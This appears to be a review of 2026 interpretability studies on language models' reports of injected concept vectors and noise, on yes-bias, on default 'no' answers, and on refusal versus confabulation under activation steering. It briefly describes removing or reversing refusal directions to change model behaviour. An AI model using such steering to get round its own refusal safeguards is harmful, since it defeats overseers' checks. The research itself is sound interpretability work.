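This experiment can't show that the model detects injections if adding any vector makes it more likely to say "yes", because it would then report more injections without detecting them. The absence of false reports on trials without an injection doesn't rule out this bias, since those trials contain no vector that could produce it. Naming the right word is also weak evidence of detection, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection.

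As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. Very strong injections made the answers incoherent, neither "yes" nor "no".

The result was different when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 a vaguer question, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup. Injection raised "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only two of those answers showed any sign that the model had detected the injected word. So the same kind of disturbance can produce many more "yes" answers to a question with no clear answer while leaving answers to clear questions unchanged.

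Random directions had a weaker effect. A concept vector at strength 2 was enough for Opus 4.1 to report an injection, but a random vector had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Even at that length, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

### The shift in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B and got the opposite result on the control questions. They added vectors for ten concepts to the tokens of a single sentence, then asked whether the model had detected an injected thought in that sentence. They measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, or about a 2% chance of "YES" if we ignore all other tokens.

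At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection raised this difference by 3.19. On control questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the same injection raised it by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The apparent detection was therefore entirely a shift unrelated to the content of the question.

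On average, the model still leaned towards "no" in that setting. Adding the rise of 3.19 to its usual preference of −3.96 gives −0.77, or about a 32% chance of "YES". Hahami and colleagues report an adjusted detection accuracy of 97.3%, but they count any rise above the usual preference as a detection, even if the model still favours "no".

The shift also depends heavily on where the injection happens. These are the averages over the five strengths:

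| Layer | Shift on the detection question | Shift on the control questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 12 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 20 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| 24 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

From layer 8 on, injection made "yes" slightly less likely. The average control shift over all eight layers is only +0.02, so "yes-bias" describes only the earliest layers of this model. Injection strength probably explains part of the pattern. Hahami and colleagues used vectors of a fixed length, but the residual stream grows with depth, so the same vector disturbs layer 0 much more than layer 30.

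The injection may not be what causes the small negative values. They are nearly the same from layer 16 to layer 30, even though attention has almost no layers left to carry a change made to an earlier sentence at layer 30 to the answer. A slight mismatch between the injected trials and the baseline would produce the same pattern.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the correct answer to every control question was "no". A disturbance that only made the model less certain would also raise "yes" on such questions, as the base-rate example in the first section showed. The close match between the two shifts does suggest that the injection pushed the model towards "yes". If it had instead shrunk every logit difference by the same fraction, the question with the firmer "no" would have shifted further. The shifts would then match only if the model had been about equally sure that it detected nothing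 and that the Earth isn't flat, which seems unlikely. Asking a few questions whose answer is "yes" would have settled which explanation is right.

The model did have usable information about the injection. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. A general tendency to say "yes" can't help with either task. Both abilities were limited to early layers and had largely disappeared by about layer 11.

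### One correlation and two readings

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, reports the correlation of 0.999 again. Its main text treats the correlation as proof of yes-bias, but an appendix treats it as evidence that the model's "yes" answers reflect "genuine sensitivity" to the injection.

Resolving the disagreement depends on what another number, −0.006 ± 0.033, measures. The main text gives it as the shift on the detection question minus the shift on the control questions, but the appendix gives it as the shift on the control question alone. If the control shifted very little while the detection question shifted a lot, the appendix would be right. The correlation wouldn't contradict this, because correlation ignores size. Shifts on the control could be a hundredth as large as those on the detection question and still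 correlate almost perfectly with them.

But the earlier paper's figures rule this out for its 40 settings, which are the same layers and strengths that the later paper's main text uses. The control shifts there reached +3.22, so a spread of 0.033 can't describe them, but it fits the difference between the two questions very well. The appendix describes a separate experiment with other layers, much larger strengths and a single control question, whether 1 + 1 = 3. It would be a strange coincidence for that experiment to produce the same correlation, average and spread. The evidence therefore supports the main text's reading, and the appendix looks like a mislabelled copy of the main text's numbers.

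### Larger models and less certain questions

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) used a stricter version of the injection test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept vector in the middle third of the layers while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question, so any effect had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier text. With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

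They also asked 34 control questions of four kinds. With the prompt that correctly described the injection, the results were:

| Kind of question | Example | Largest shift from injection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 points |
| Clear "yes" | Is the Earth a planet? | Under 0.2 points |
| Debatable | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
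| Common misconception | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The first two rows contradict the Llama result less strongly than they appear to, because the two studies use different units. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01%, a push of 3 logits raises it only to about 0.2%, so a push as large as the one in Llama could go unnoticed on questions with very firm answers. The debatable questions are more informative. A push of 3 logits would take an answer from 50% to 95%, while a rise of 8 points from 50% needs a push of only about 0.3 logits. This model therefore seems to have no large general push toward "yes", provided that the individual debatable questions, and not just their average, start near 50%.

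Answers to the misconception questions shifted most, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about the injection. It is therefore hard to treat a rise in "yes" answers as evidence that the model detected the injection, even when its answers to the factual control questions don't change.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random directions, one for each concept and random seed, which they call norm-matched Gaussian noise. Over 16 prompts, these raised "yes" on the injection question by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. One prompt was an outlier at +10.9 points, so the other fifteen must average about −0.5, and random directions had no general tendency to produce "yes" here. The outlier combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a poetic text about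 attention, which again suggests that answers to unclear questions are easier to change.

In a smaller replication on Llama 3.3 70B, injection raised the "yes" rate by 50.5 points from a low baseline when the model had no document, but lowered it by about 24 points when the model had the document about access to earlier states. With that document, the model answered "yes" 97% of the time even without an injection, and its accuracy fell to 37.9%. Accuracy here is the average of the "yes" rate with an injection and the "no" rate without one, so the "yes" rate with an injection must have been about 73%. The vector was active while the model read the document, so it may have weakened the document's effect on the model's answers.

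Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 20 questions that should all get "no", each with 750 combinations of vector, layer and strength. On most of them, steering produced "yes" less than 1% of the time. The exceptions include questions that the models had got wrong, or at least answered "yes" to, before any steering:

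| Question | Model | Answer without steering | "Yes" with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you remember our previous conversations? | Qwen | Yes | 54.0% |
| Can diamonds be destroyed by ordinary household fires? | Qwen | Yes | 51.5% |
| Can diamonds be destroyed by ordinary household fires? | Llama | Yes | 30.1% |
| Do you have a special interest in fruits? | Qwen | No | 22.7% |
| Do snakes have eyelids? | Llama | No | 11.2% |
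| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Qwen | No | 0.4% |

The first three rows happen to work like a test with mirrored questions. If steering pushed these models towards "yes", answers that were already "yes" should have stayed "yes", but a large share flipped to "no". This fits a loss of certainty better than a bias towards "yes". It is only a hint, though, because Lederman and Mahowald asked each question just once without steering, and the models might not have said "yes" every time.

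They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" inside the network. Steering mostly lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" for the unrelated questions. When the question was about an injected thought, steering raised the ratio in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model went on to answer "no".

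The prompt mattered a great deal. Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording of the injection experiment, including the statement that half the trials would be controls, but changed what the question was about. When steered at layer 30 with the highest strength, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent answers that it had hands it could feel. It said in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, whereas without steering it always answered "no" to that question. At many layers, both models reported a thought injected into another model about as often as one injected into themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model.

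The yes-bias here depends on the prompt. When the researcher presents an unfamiliar claim as true half the time, the model seems to have little support for answering "no", and steering can then change its answer. In the layers where Lederman and Mahowald think detection is most credible, the rate of "yes" answers for injected thoughts stayed above the rates for all of these controls. The model's rate also differed between questions about itself and questions about another model, which they originally read as a sign of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in this reading after finding that longer prompts also lowered the rate for questions about the model itself.

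All these rates exclude incoherent answers, and the study kept settings in which as few as 5% of the answers at some layers were coherent. The rates at those layers are therefore based on a small and possibly unusual share of the answers.

### Plain noise, with questions in both directions

Most of the experiments so far used vectors with an intended meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero used disturbances with no intended meaning and included the mirrored questions that the Llama experiment lacked. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. They applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to the output of every attention and feed-forward sublayer, but only on the tokens of one target sentence.

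They began by showing each model two sentences, disturbing one, and asking which one was disturbed. Every model reached an accuracy of around 80% or more at a high enough dose, and most reached 100%. A model could do this without recognizing the disturbance if it tended to choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check, the team asked ordinary comprehension questions about the two sentences, such as which one was about animals. Models with that tendency would have been wrong about half the time. The models stayed above 95% accuracy up to a certain dose, which was always higher than the dose at which they began to identify the disturbed sentence.

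Most models did not assign a lower probability to disturbed sentences, so low probability could not have been another shortcut for those models. When the disturbed sentence came second, it usually had a *higher* probability than its undisturbed version.

The comprehension test also set an upper limit on the dose for the later experiments. For dropout, the limit ranged from 46% of coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B to 86% in Seed-OSS-36B. By the formula in the first section, these limits correspond to errors about 0.9 to 2.5 times as long as the sublayer's own output, at every layer. Quite surprisingly, the models could still answer simple questions about the text under such severe disturbances.

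The team then showed each model a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest dose, most models answered "yes" at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise, but Llama, Olmo and Gemma did so less often.

Rising "yes" rates are exactly what yes-bias would produce, so the team repeated the test with twelve unrelated questions:

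| Correct answer | Example | How often models said "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Is the sentence in French? | At most 17.1%, and at most 6.4% in every model but Qwen3-32B and Olmo |
| "Yes" | Is the sentence in English? | At least 98.0% without a disturbance in every model but Llama, falling slightly at high doses in most |
| None | Did a coin I flipped earlier land on heads? | Different for each model |

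A push towards "yes" strong enough to explain the detection results would have appeared in the first row. The small shifts there are go towards the middle from both ends, as we would expect if noise destroys a little information. A small push is hardest to rule out on the questions with no answer. Fornasiere and colleagues attribute the differences between models on those questions to each model's own prior, its tendency to prefer one answer when it has no evidence either way.

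This is the best evidence against a general yes-bias from noise, but it has two limits. First, the noise affected only the target sentence, so the model processed the question and produced its answer with undisturbed activations. In a quantized model, the rounded weights affect every token. Second, the detection prompt listed "yes" and "no" as lettered options in random order. If the models also answered the control questions by letter, a bias toward the word "yes" itself would have had little effect on the results.

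Both this study and the one that found yes-bias used Llama 3.1 8B, but their results need not conflict. When attention pools over many tokens, it partly cancels out fresh noise but not a fixed vector. Hahami and colleagues also recorded shifts in logits, which can be large without changing the most probable answer. In Llama, at least, whether "yes" becomes noticeably more common may depend on whether the disturbance is a fixed vector at layer 0 or noise spread over all layers.

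A strong preference for one label can hide most of what a model is able to report, even when the labels aren't "yes" and "no". When the LawZero team asked Qwen3-32B whether they had applied dropout or noise, it answered "dropout" in more than 95% of trials at the lowest doses, whether or not this was correct. At higher doses it became more accurate for both disturbances, but it still recognized noise only 14.5% of the time. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter", it had almost no preference between them and identified noise correctly in up to 86.7% of trials. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same improvement for both disturbances.

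### The default "no"

A model's default answer can largely hide its ability to detect a disturbance. Olmo 3.1 32B located disturbed sentences almost perfectly but rarely said "yes" when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed.

Signal detection theory explains how both can be true. Suppose the evidence for a disturbance is a number that varies randomly around 0 for normal sentences and around 2 for disturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The model says "yes" when the number exceeds some criterion. With a criterion of 1, it says "yes" to 84% of disturbed sentences and 16% of normal ones. With a criterion of 3, the figures are 16% and 0.1%. The evidence is equally good in both cases, and if the model only has to pick which of two sentences was disturbed, it will be right 92% of the time with either criterion.

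Olmo's developers published checkpoints from each training stage, so Fornasiere and colleagues could see when the model's criterion for answering "yes" moved. The base model answered "yes" at chance with or without a disturbance, although it could already locate disturbed sentences. After supervised fine-tuning on example responses, "yes" became more common as the dose increased. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, then lowered the rate of "yes" at all doses, and a final stage of reinforcement learning lowered it a little more.

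They had suspected that this training taught Olmo to deny having unusual internal states. The control questions suggest that it taught Olmo to answer "no" when unsure, whatever the subject. DPO reduced Olmo's tendency to say "yes" even more on questions with no answer, such as the one about the coin, and did not change it on questions whose answer was "yes".

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a default "no" to particular features, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Features are units of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote a negative answer when the prompt asks about an injected thought. Others, which they call evidence carriers, come soon after the injection and respond more strongly to larger disturbances. Different vectors activate different evidence carriers,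 but these all suppress a common set of gates, which leads the model to say "yes".

The effect does not depend on the vector pointing in a "yes" direction. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the result with both signs. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, the model reported an injection for both signs. If the vector simply pushed the model towards "yes", reversing it would push the model towards "no". Lindsey similarly found that the negatives of concept vectors were about as effective as the originals at a suitable strength. Many different disturbances could produce this response, since it depends more on the disturbance's size than on its direction.

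Refusal training seems to strengthen the default. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false reports when nothing had been injected also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. The gates and evidence carriers still worked after this removal, so they are not just a form of refusal.

The same study also examined Olmo after different training stages, using concept vectors instead of noise. DPO was the first stage after which the model reported injections more often with one than without, by 9.8 points. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model reported injections very often without one and 11.5 points less often with one. Here too, a disturbance lowered the rate of "yes" when it was already high, though some of the drop could come from answers that the injection had made incoherent.

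This differs from the noise results, in which supervised fine-tuning was enough to make the model say "yes" more often as the noise increased. Responses to the two kinds of disturbance may depend on different components. In both studies, preference training establishes the default "no". This lowers both false alarms and correct reports in one study and makes the reports informative in the other.

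If models answer "no" by default and a disturbance can switch that default off, this would explain most of the conflicting results on yes-bias. Answers based on firm knowledge, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, should hardly change. A "no" that the model gives only because it has no reason to say "yes" should be much easier to overturn, and the increases in "yes" answers in Claude, both Qwen models and Llama 405B are roughly confined to questions of that kind. The explanation doesn't fit the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where answers about firm facts changed as much as answers to the question about injected thoughts. Nobody has yet shown that the gates in Gemma affect answers to other unsettled questions. Switching the gates off in an undisturbed model and asking about the coin would test this.

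### Agreement with the user

None of these studies measures sycophancy. In the closest experiment, a researcher raises the possibility that Qwen has hands but takes no position on whether it does. A test of sycophancy must have the user state a view, and must vary that view separately from the correct answer.

To see why, suppose that a language model's logit difference between "yes" and "no" is the sum of three parts: ±3 for the correct answer, ±1 for the user's stated view, and a yes-bias that starts at zero. The table gives the probability that the model agrees with the user after different kinds of damage.

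| Change to the model | User is wrong, agreeing means "yes" | User is wrong, agreeing means "no" | User is right, agreeing means "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% | 98% |
| Yes-bias of 1 | 27% | 5% | 99% |
| User's view counts twice as much | 27% | 27% | 99% |
| Knowledge of the answer halved | 38% | 38% | 92% |
| Knowledge and user's view both halved | 27% | 27% | 88% |

Agreement with wrong users more than doubles in every case, so a test that used only the first column would count every case as sycophancy. The second column separates out yes-bias, and the third shows whether the user's view has more influence or the model has a weaker grasp of the facts. The first column is most misleading in the last row, where the user's view has less influence than before but agreement with wrong users still rises because the model's ability to resist that view has fallen even more.

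The most relevant steering study from the first section is the one by Luo and colleagues, in which steering Qwen3-14B in random directions moved it away from the user's stated view on average. This counts against the idea that a disturbed model becomes more agreeable, at least for this model and layer.

The user's statement may have lost some of its influence. Something similar may have happened in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment with Llama 70B. A document had brought the model's rate of "yes" answers to 97%, and injecting vectors while the model read the document reduced the rate to about 73%. The parallel is loose, because the document described how models work rather than stating a user's opinion, and the injected vectors had a meaning.

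None of the evidence here directly shows whether noise or quantization makes a model more sycophantic. The noise experiments didn't include users with opinions, and the sycophancy experiments used fixed vectors. Quantization could plausibly make a model more or less sycophantic. Rounding errors could make the model less likely to contradict a user who is wrong by degrading its recall of rarely used facts, or they could reduce the user's influence by degrading how it processes the conversation.

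The LawZero method could separate these effects, because it can disturb one sentence without disturbing the rest of the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain a short passage with the correct answer, followed by a user's mistaken opinion. If lost information is the main cause, adding noise to the passage should make the model agree with the user more often, and adding it to the opinion should make the model agree less often. If disturbance itself promotes agreement, the model should agree more often in both cases.

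## Does a disturbed model admit ignorance or make something up?

A model that has lost access to a fact can decline to answer, or it can confabulate, giving a fluent and confident answer that it has no basis for. Declining would be the more convenient fallback, since users would at least know that something was missing. The few relevant experiments suggest that a very large disturbance moves a model towards whatever it usually does with questions it can't answer. For Llama 3.2 3B that is refusing, and for Qwen3-1.7B it is inventing. At moderate doses, random pushes have little consistent effect. ("Refusal" in this section means declining for lack of knowledge, not for safety.)

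### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a mechanism that makes "I can't answer" the default. Features that respond to familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, inhibit this default, and the model then answers. The model makes up an answer when this mechanism misfires. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model lacks the information to answer a question about him.

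In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found related features in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. In the middle layers, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" or a film called *20 Angry Men*.

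Next, the researchers steered the 2-billion-parameter chat model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature produced refusals almost every time, and removing its direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" feature made them only slightly rarer. Both added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, but their size alone doesn't seem to have caused the refusals, since the "known" vector had the opposite effect.

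These results fit Anthropic's circuit, in which the model refuses by default unless it recognizes the name. But they fit at least as well a design in which the model refuses only when a detector responds to an unfamiliar name. If recognition switched refusal off, adding the "known" feature should have stopped most refusals, and it didn't. If damage erases everything the model has computed about a name, a model that refuses by default will still refuse, but one that relies on a detector will answer because the damage also silences the detector.

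Recognition also affects recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend less to that name when the "unknown" feature is active, even if the name is famous. A disturbance that damages recognition may therefore prevent the model from recalling some facts.

### What each kind of damage should do

Suppose a model with Anthropic's circuit refuses whenever the strength of its default towards refusal minus the strength of recognition is above zero. Suppose also that the default is 2, and that recognition is 5 for a familiar name and 1 for an unfamiliar one.

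| Damage | Score for a familiar name | Score for an unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0, answers | +1.0, refuses |
| Recognition cut to 30% | +0.5, refuses | +1.7, refuses |
| Default cut to 30% | −4.4, answers | −0.4, invents |
| Both cut to 30% | −0.9, answers | +0.3, refuses |

Damage to the model's recognition of names makes it refuse questions it could have answered, while damage to its default of refusing makes it invent answers about names it doesn't know. Damage that weakens both equally doesn't change which questions the model answers, but it narrows the margins, so a small random error can then change the decision in either direction.

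The score doesn't measure whether the model knows the relevant facts. If a disturbance erases a fact but not the model's recognition of the name, the model will invent an answer, as in the Karpathy example. A good test therefore needs questions about both familiar and unfamiliar names, and it has to check whether the model answers and whether its answers are correct.

### Refusal openings that end in answers

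Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three small models on ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 about obscure ones and 488 about events after the models' supposed training cutoff. All three models got 30 to 32% right, but their refusal rates differed widely. Among the post-cutoff questions that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5%, Gemma 2 2B 55.2% and Qwen3-1.7B 37.4%.

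Qwen never refused a question about earlier facts, although it answered 156 of them incorrectly. For example, it said Theodore Roosevelt was US president from 1909 to 1913, when the president was William Howard Taft. Qwen seems to need a cue such as a recent date before it refuses, and not knowing the answer is apparently not enough. Kazei concludes that Qwen tries to answer by default and refuses only as an exception, which is the reverse of how Claude works.

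A search through 32,768 features of Qwen's last layer supports this view. Kazei found one feature that makes the model open with a refusal phrase, but none that marks an invented answer. We would expect this if the model invents answers through the same process it ordinarily uses to answer, when the fact is missing. But the features captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so the search could have missed a feature that marks invention.

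Even Qwen's refusals are not always admissions of ignorance. One stated that there was no US Secretary of the Treasury as of January 2025, which is a false claim phrased like a refusal. Qwen3-1.7B itself graded every answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. Kazei had Google's Deep Research, a stricter grader with web search, regrade the answers, and it reclassified 38 of Qwen's 147 refusals as wrong.

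Kazei then looked for a direction in Qwen's activations that separates upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and pushed the activations both ways along it. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind. The dose is given as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream vector, and a positive dose pushes towards refusal.

| Dose | Wrong answers: now open like a refusal | Wrong answers: now refusals | Refusals: still refusals | Correct answers: still correct |
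|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 17% | 93% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| +0.3 | 50% | 13% | 100% | 87% |
| +0.9 | 97% | 30% | 100% | 57% |
| +1.8 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 53% |

At a dose of 0.9, nearly all the invented answers began like refusals, mostly with "As", but fewer than a third ended as refusals. Asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Both answers were wrong, since the director is Jacques Audiard.

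Kazei added the vector after Qwen's last layer, and only at the last token of the prompt, which explains why the effect was so shallow. No later layer processes the changed activations, and later tokens can't attend to them, so the vector can change only the choice of the first token of the response. After that, the model computes normally from the text so far. Forcing the first word to be "As", without adding the vector, led to refusals on 37% of the same 30 questions, and forcing "No" led to refusals on 27%.

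The pushes away from refusal gave roughly the results predicted for a damaged default. At the largest negative dose, 77% of the refusals became wrong answers, while 93% of the correct answers survived. So the refusals had not been suppressing much knowledge. But a push this late only bypasses the default, because the circuit has already finished any work it does.

### Twelve answers from Llama

The same experiment on Llama 3.2 3B produced what looks like the clearest case of a model falling back on refusal. Kazei pushed Llama along its own refusal direction at doses of up to about eight times the length of the residual stream. Strong pushes of either sign turned most wrong answers into refusals, according to the grader:

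| Dose | 12 wrong answers: now refusals | 15 refusals: still refusals |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | 83% | 80% |
| −2.6 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| +2.6 | 8% | 100% |
| +7.7 | 75% | 93% |

If pushing a model towards refusal and pushing it away from refusal both produce refusals, the direction's meaning can't be the cause. Kazei attributes the refusals to the size of the push, which would make refusal a fallback in the sense used here, since the disturbance did not encode it.

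The way Kazei chose the questions provides a simpler explanation. Llama failed 487 of the post-cutoff questions, refusing 475 and inventing answers to 12. Those 12 make up the first group, so it started with no refusals and could only gain them. If a strong push just made Llama answer again from scratch, without favouring refusal, we would expect about 97% refusals in both groups, which is higher than the observed rates.

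If the 15 tested refusals are typical of the 475, we can also estimate the effect on all 487 questions. At a dose of −7.7, Llama would still refuse about 80% of the 475 and would refuse ten of the other 12, for an overall refusal rate of 80%. At +7.7, the overall rate would be 93%. The original rate was 97.5%, so the strong pushes probably made Llama refuse slightly less often. The sample of 15 is too small to be sure of the size of the drop.

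It is harder to tell whether the 12 answers became real refusals or broken text. Without a push, all 12 began like refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not aware of", but then gave an answer anyway. According to Kazei, the pushed answers were shorter and read like refusals, but none opened with Llama's usual refusal words. The paper prints only one strongly pushed answer, and it comes from the other group. Asked about a Marvel film, Llama originally said it wasn't aware of one, but after the push it answered "X-Men '97", which is wrong but readable.

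As in Qwen, the vector was added after the last layer, so it could change only the first token. At a dose of 7.7, rescaling reduces the original activation to about 13% of its strength, so the vector largely determines that token regardless of the question. Llama then writes the rest undisturbed. Because it nearly always refuses such questions, a refusal is to be expected even after an odd first word. Most of the 12 are therefore probably readable refusals, but they reflect Llama's normal behavior more than its behavior when disturbed.

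The grading is somewhat uncertain. Qwen3-1.7B graded Llama's answers too, with no category for incoherent text, and nobody independently checked its labels for Llama. A model from the Claude family checked the labels on 60 answers from pushed models and agreed with 85% of them, but all 60 answers came from Qwen. Pushing Gemma away from refusal, at about six times the length of the residual stream, produced answers that began with garbled Cyrillic or French words. The grader still labelled as refusals 40% of the answers to questions Gemma had previously got wrong.

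### Pushes with no meaning

Random directions are a better test of what disturbance does by itself. Kazei tried three in Qwen, along with a direction from a classifier trained on shuffled labels. At a dose of 0.3, at least 29 of 30 refusals remained refusals under every control, compared with 6 to 12 under the real refusal directions. No control produced more than four refusals among the 30 wrong answers at doses up to 0.9. But under some controls, up to 40% of the answers opened like refusals, compared with 10% without a push. This rise may come from the shuffled-label classifier, since controls of this kind can overlap with the real direction.

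At a dose of 1.2, one of the three random directions turned 16 of Qwen's 30 refusals into wrong answers. That left at most 47% as refusals, close to Qwen's 37.4% refusal rate across all the post-cutoff questions it fails. The largest pushes therefore moved Llama's wrong answers towards refusal and, in one case out of three, Qwen's refusals towards wrong answers. Each change was towards the model's normal mix of the two, which looks like a return to base rates, but one random direction is very little evidence.

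The Qwen controls also change only the first token, so they can't damage recognition, which happens much earlier. In Gemma, Kazei added the vector at layer 19, several layers before the output. Two random directions at doses of 0.3 and 0.9 turned between 3% and 20% of 30 wrong answers into refusals, compared with 30% and 40% for the real direction. Kazei had again chosen these answers because they were not refusals, and Gemma normally refuses more than half of the post-cutoff questions it fails. A rise to 20% is therefore weak evidence that random directions push Gemma towards refusing.

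Another of Kazei's experiments accidentally worked like a random control. Kazei pushed Qwen at layer 18 along a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, hoping to make the answers more accurate, but pushing either way had similar effects. At the largest strength in either direction, 17 to 20% of correct answers were no longer correct, and 17% of wrong answers became correct. Most of the improvements came from the same five questions, where Qwen had apparently already been close to the right answer. Refusals among the wrong answers ranged from 0 to 17%, with no clear relation to strength. A disturbance can therefore sometimes correct a model's mistake, and in this experiment neither refusal nor invention was clearly the main response.

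In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) ran a control closer to the test needed for the circuit. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and built pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional novel *Starlight Reverie*. Other pairs contrasted ambiguous questions with clear ones, and harmful requests with harmless ones. For each type, they computed a direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, measuring how often the model declined correctly and how often it declined unnecessarily.

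Adding these directions in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting them made it answer. For example, it gave a date for the last no-hitter by a baseball team that doesn't exist. Subtracting the direction for harmful requests had a similar side effect. When asked about the cast of a film, Qwen invented an actress, and its written reasoning included a supposed check of her name. Directions for different reasons to decline therefore overlap somewhat, although the cosine similarity between the missing-knowledge and harm directions was only 0.19.

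As a control, Itai and colleagues repeated the interventions across the layers with random directions in place of the computed ones. As the strength increased, they saw no clear systematic change in how often Qwen3-4B declined answerable or unanswerable questions. The model should have declined more of the answerable questions if random damage generally weakened recognition more than the default of declining, and fewer of the unanswerable ones if it weakened the default more. The result therefore counts against both admitting ignorance and making something up as general fallbacks in this model.

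Itai and colleagues ran this control only once, however, and did not give the strengths relative to the residual stream, so we can't compare them with Kazei's. The grader also checked only whether the model declined, not whether its answer was correct or even coherent. If random pushes had made Qwen mix up who wrote real novels, the rate of declining would have stayed the same. The experiment therefore can't detect inventions caused by lost facts, which may well be the most common kind in a disturbed model.

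### Why so many apples?

In Lederman and Mahowald's injection experiment from the previous section, which used vectors for 821 concepts, models often noticed that something had disturbed them but couldn't identify it. They could have reported a thought without naming it, but Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept in 4,733 answers, and in 3,542 of them (74.8%) that concept was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Dog" came second in Qwen, at 6.0%, and third in Llama, at 5.0%.

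The injected vectors can't explain this, since they stood for hundreds of different concepts. Word frequencies, which the second section described as the simplest fallback, can't explain it either, because "apple" makes up only about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles, and nouns such as "time" and "people" are far more common. The models seem to produce something more like a typical example of a thing one could think about.

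The other wrong guesses show a similar tendency. Lederman and Mahowald compared the guesses with the injected concepts using published ratings of how concrete and how pleasant people find different words. They left out "apple", which would otherwise have dominated the results for Qwen:

| | Injected concepts | Qwen's wrong guesses, without "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.06 |
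| Pleasantness (1 to 9) | 5.79 | 6.59 |

Llama's guesses were also more concrete than the injected concepts, by 0.28 points, and more pleasant, by 0.63. They were more common words too.

These shifts are moderate at best. For Qwen, the difference is about 0.3 standard deviations in concreteness ratings and just under 0.6 in pleasantness. A few frequently guessed words could also account for much of the shift. "Dog" made up about 280 of Qwen's wrong guesses, and only 918 guesses remained in the comparison after "apple" was removed, so nearly a third of those could be "dog". Counting each guessed word once would show whether the shift extends beyond a few frequent words.

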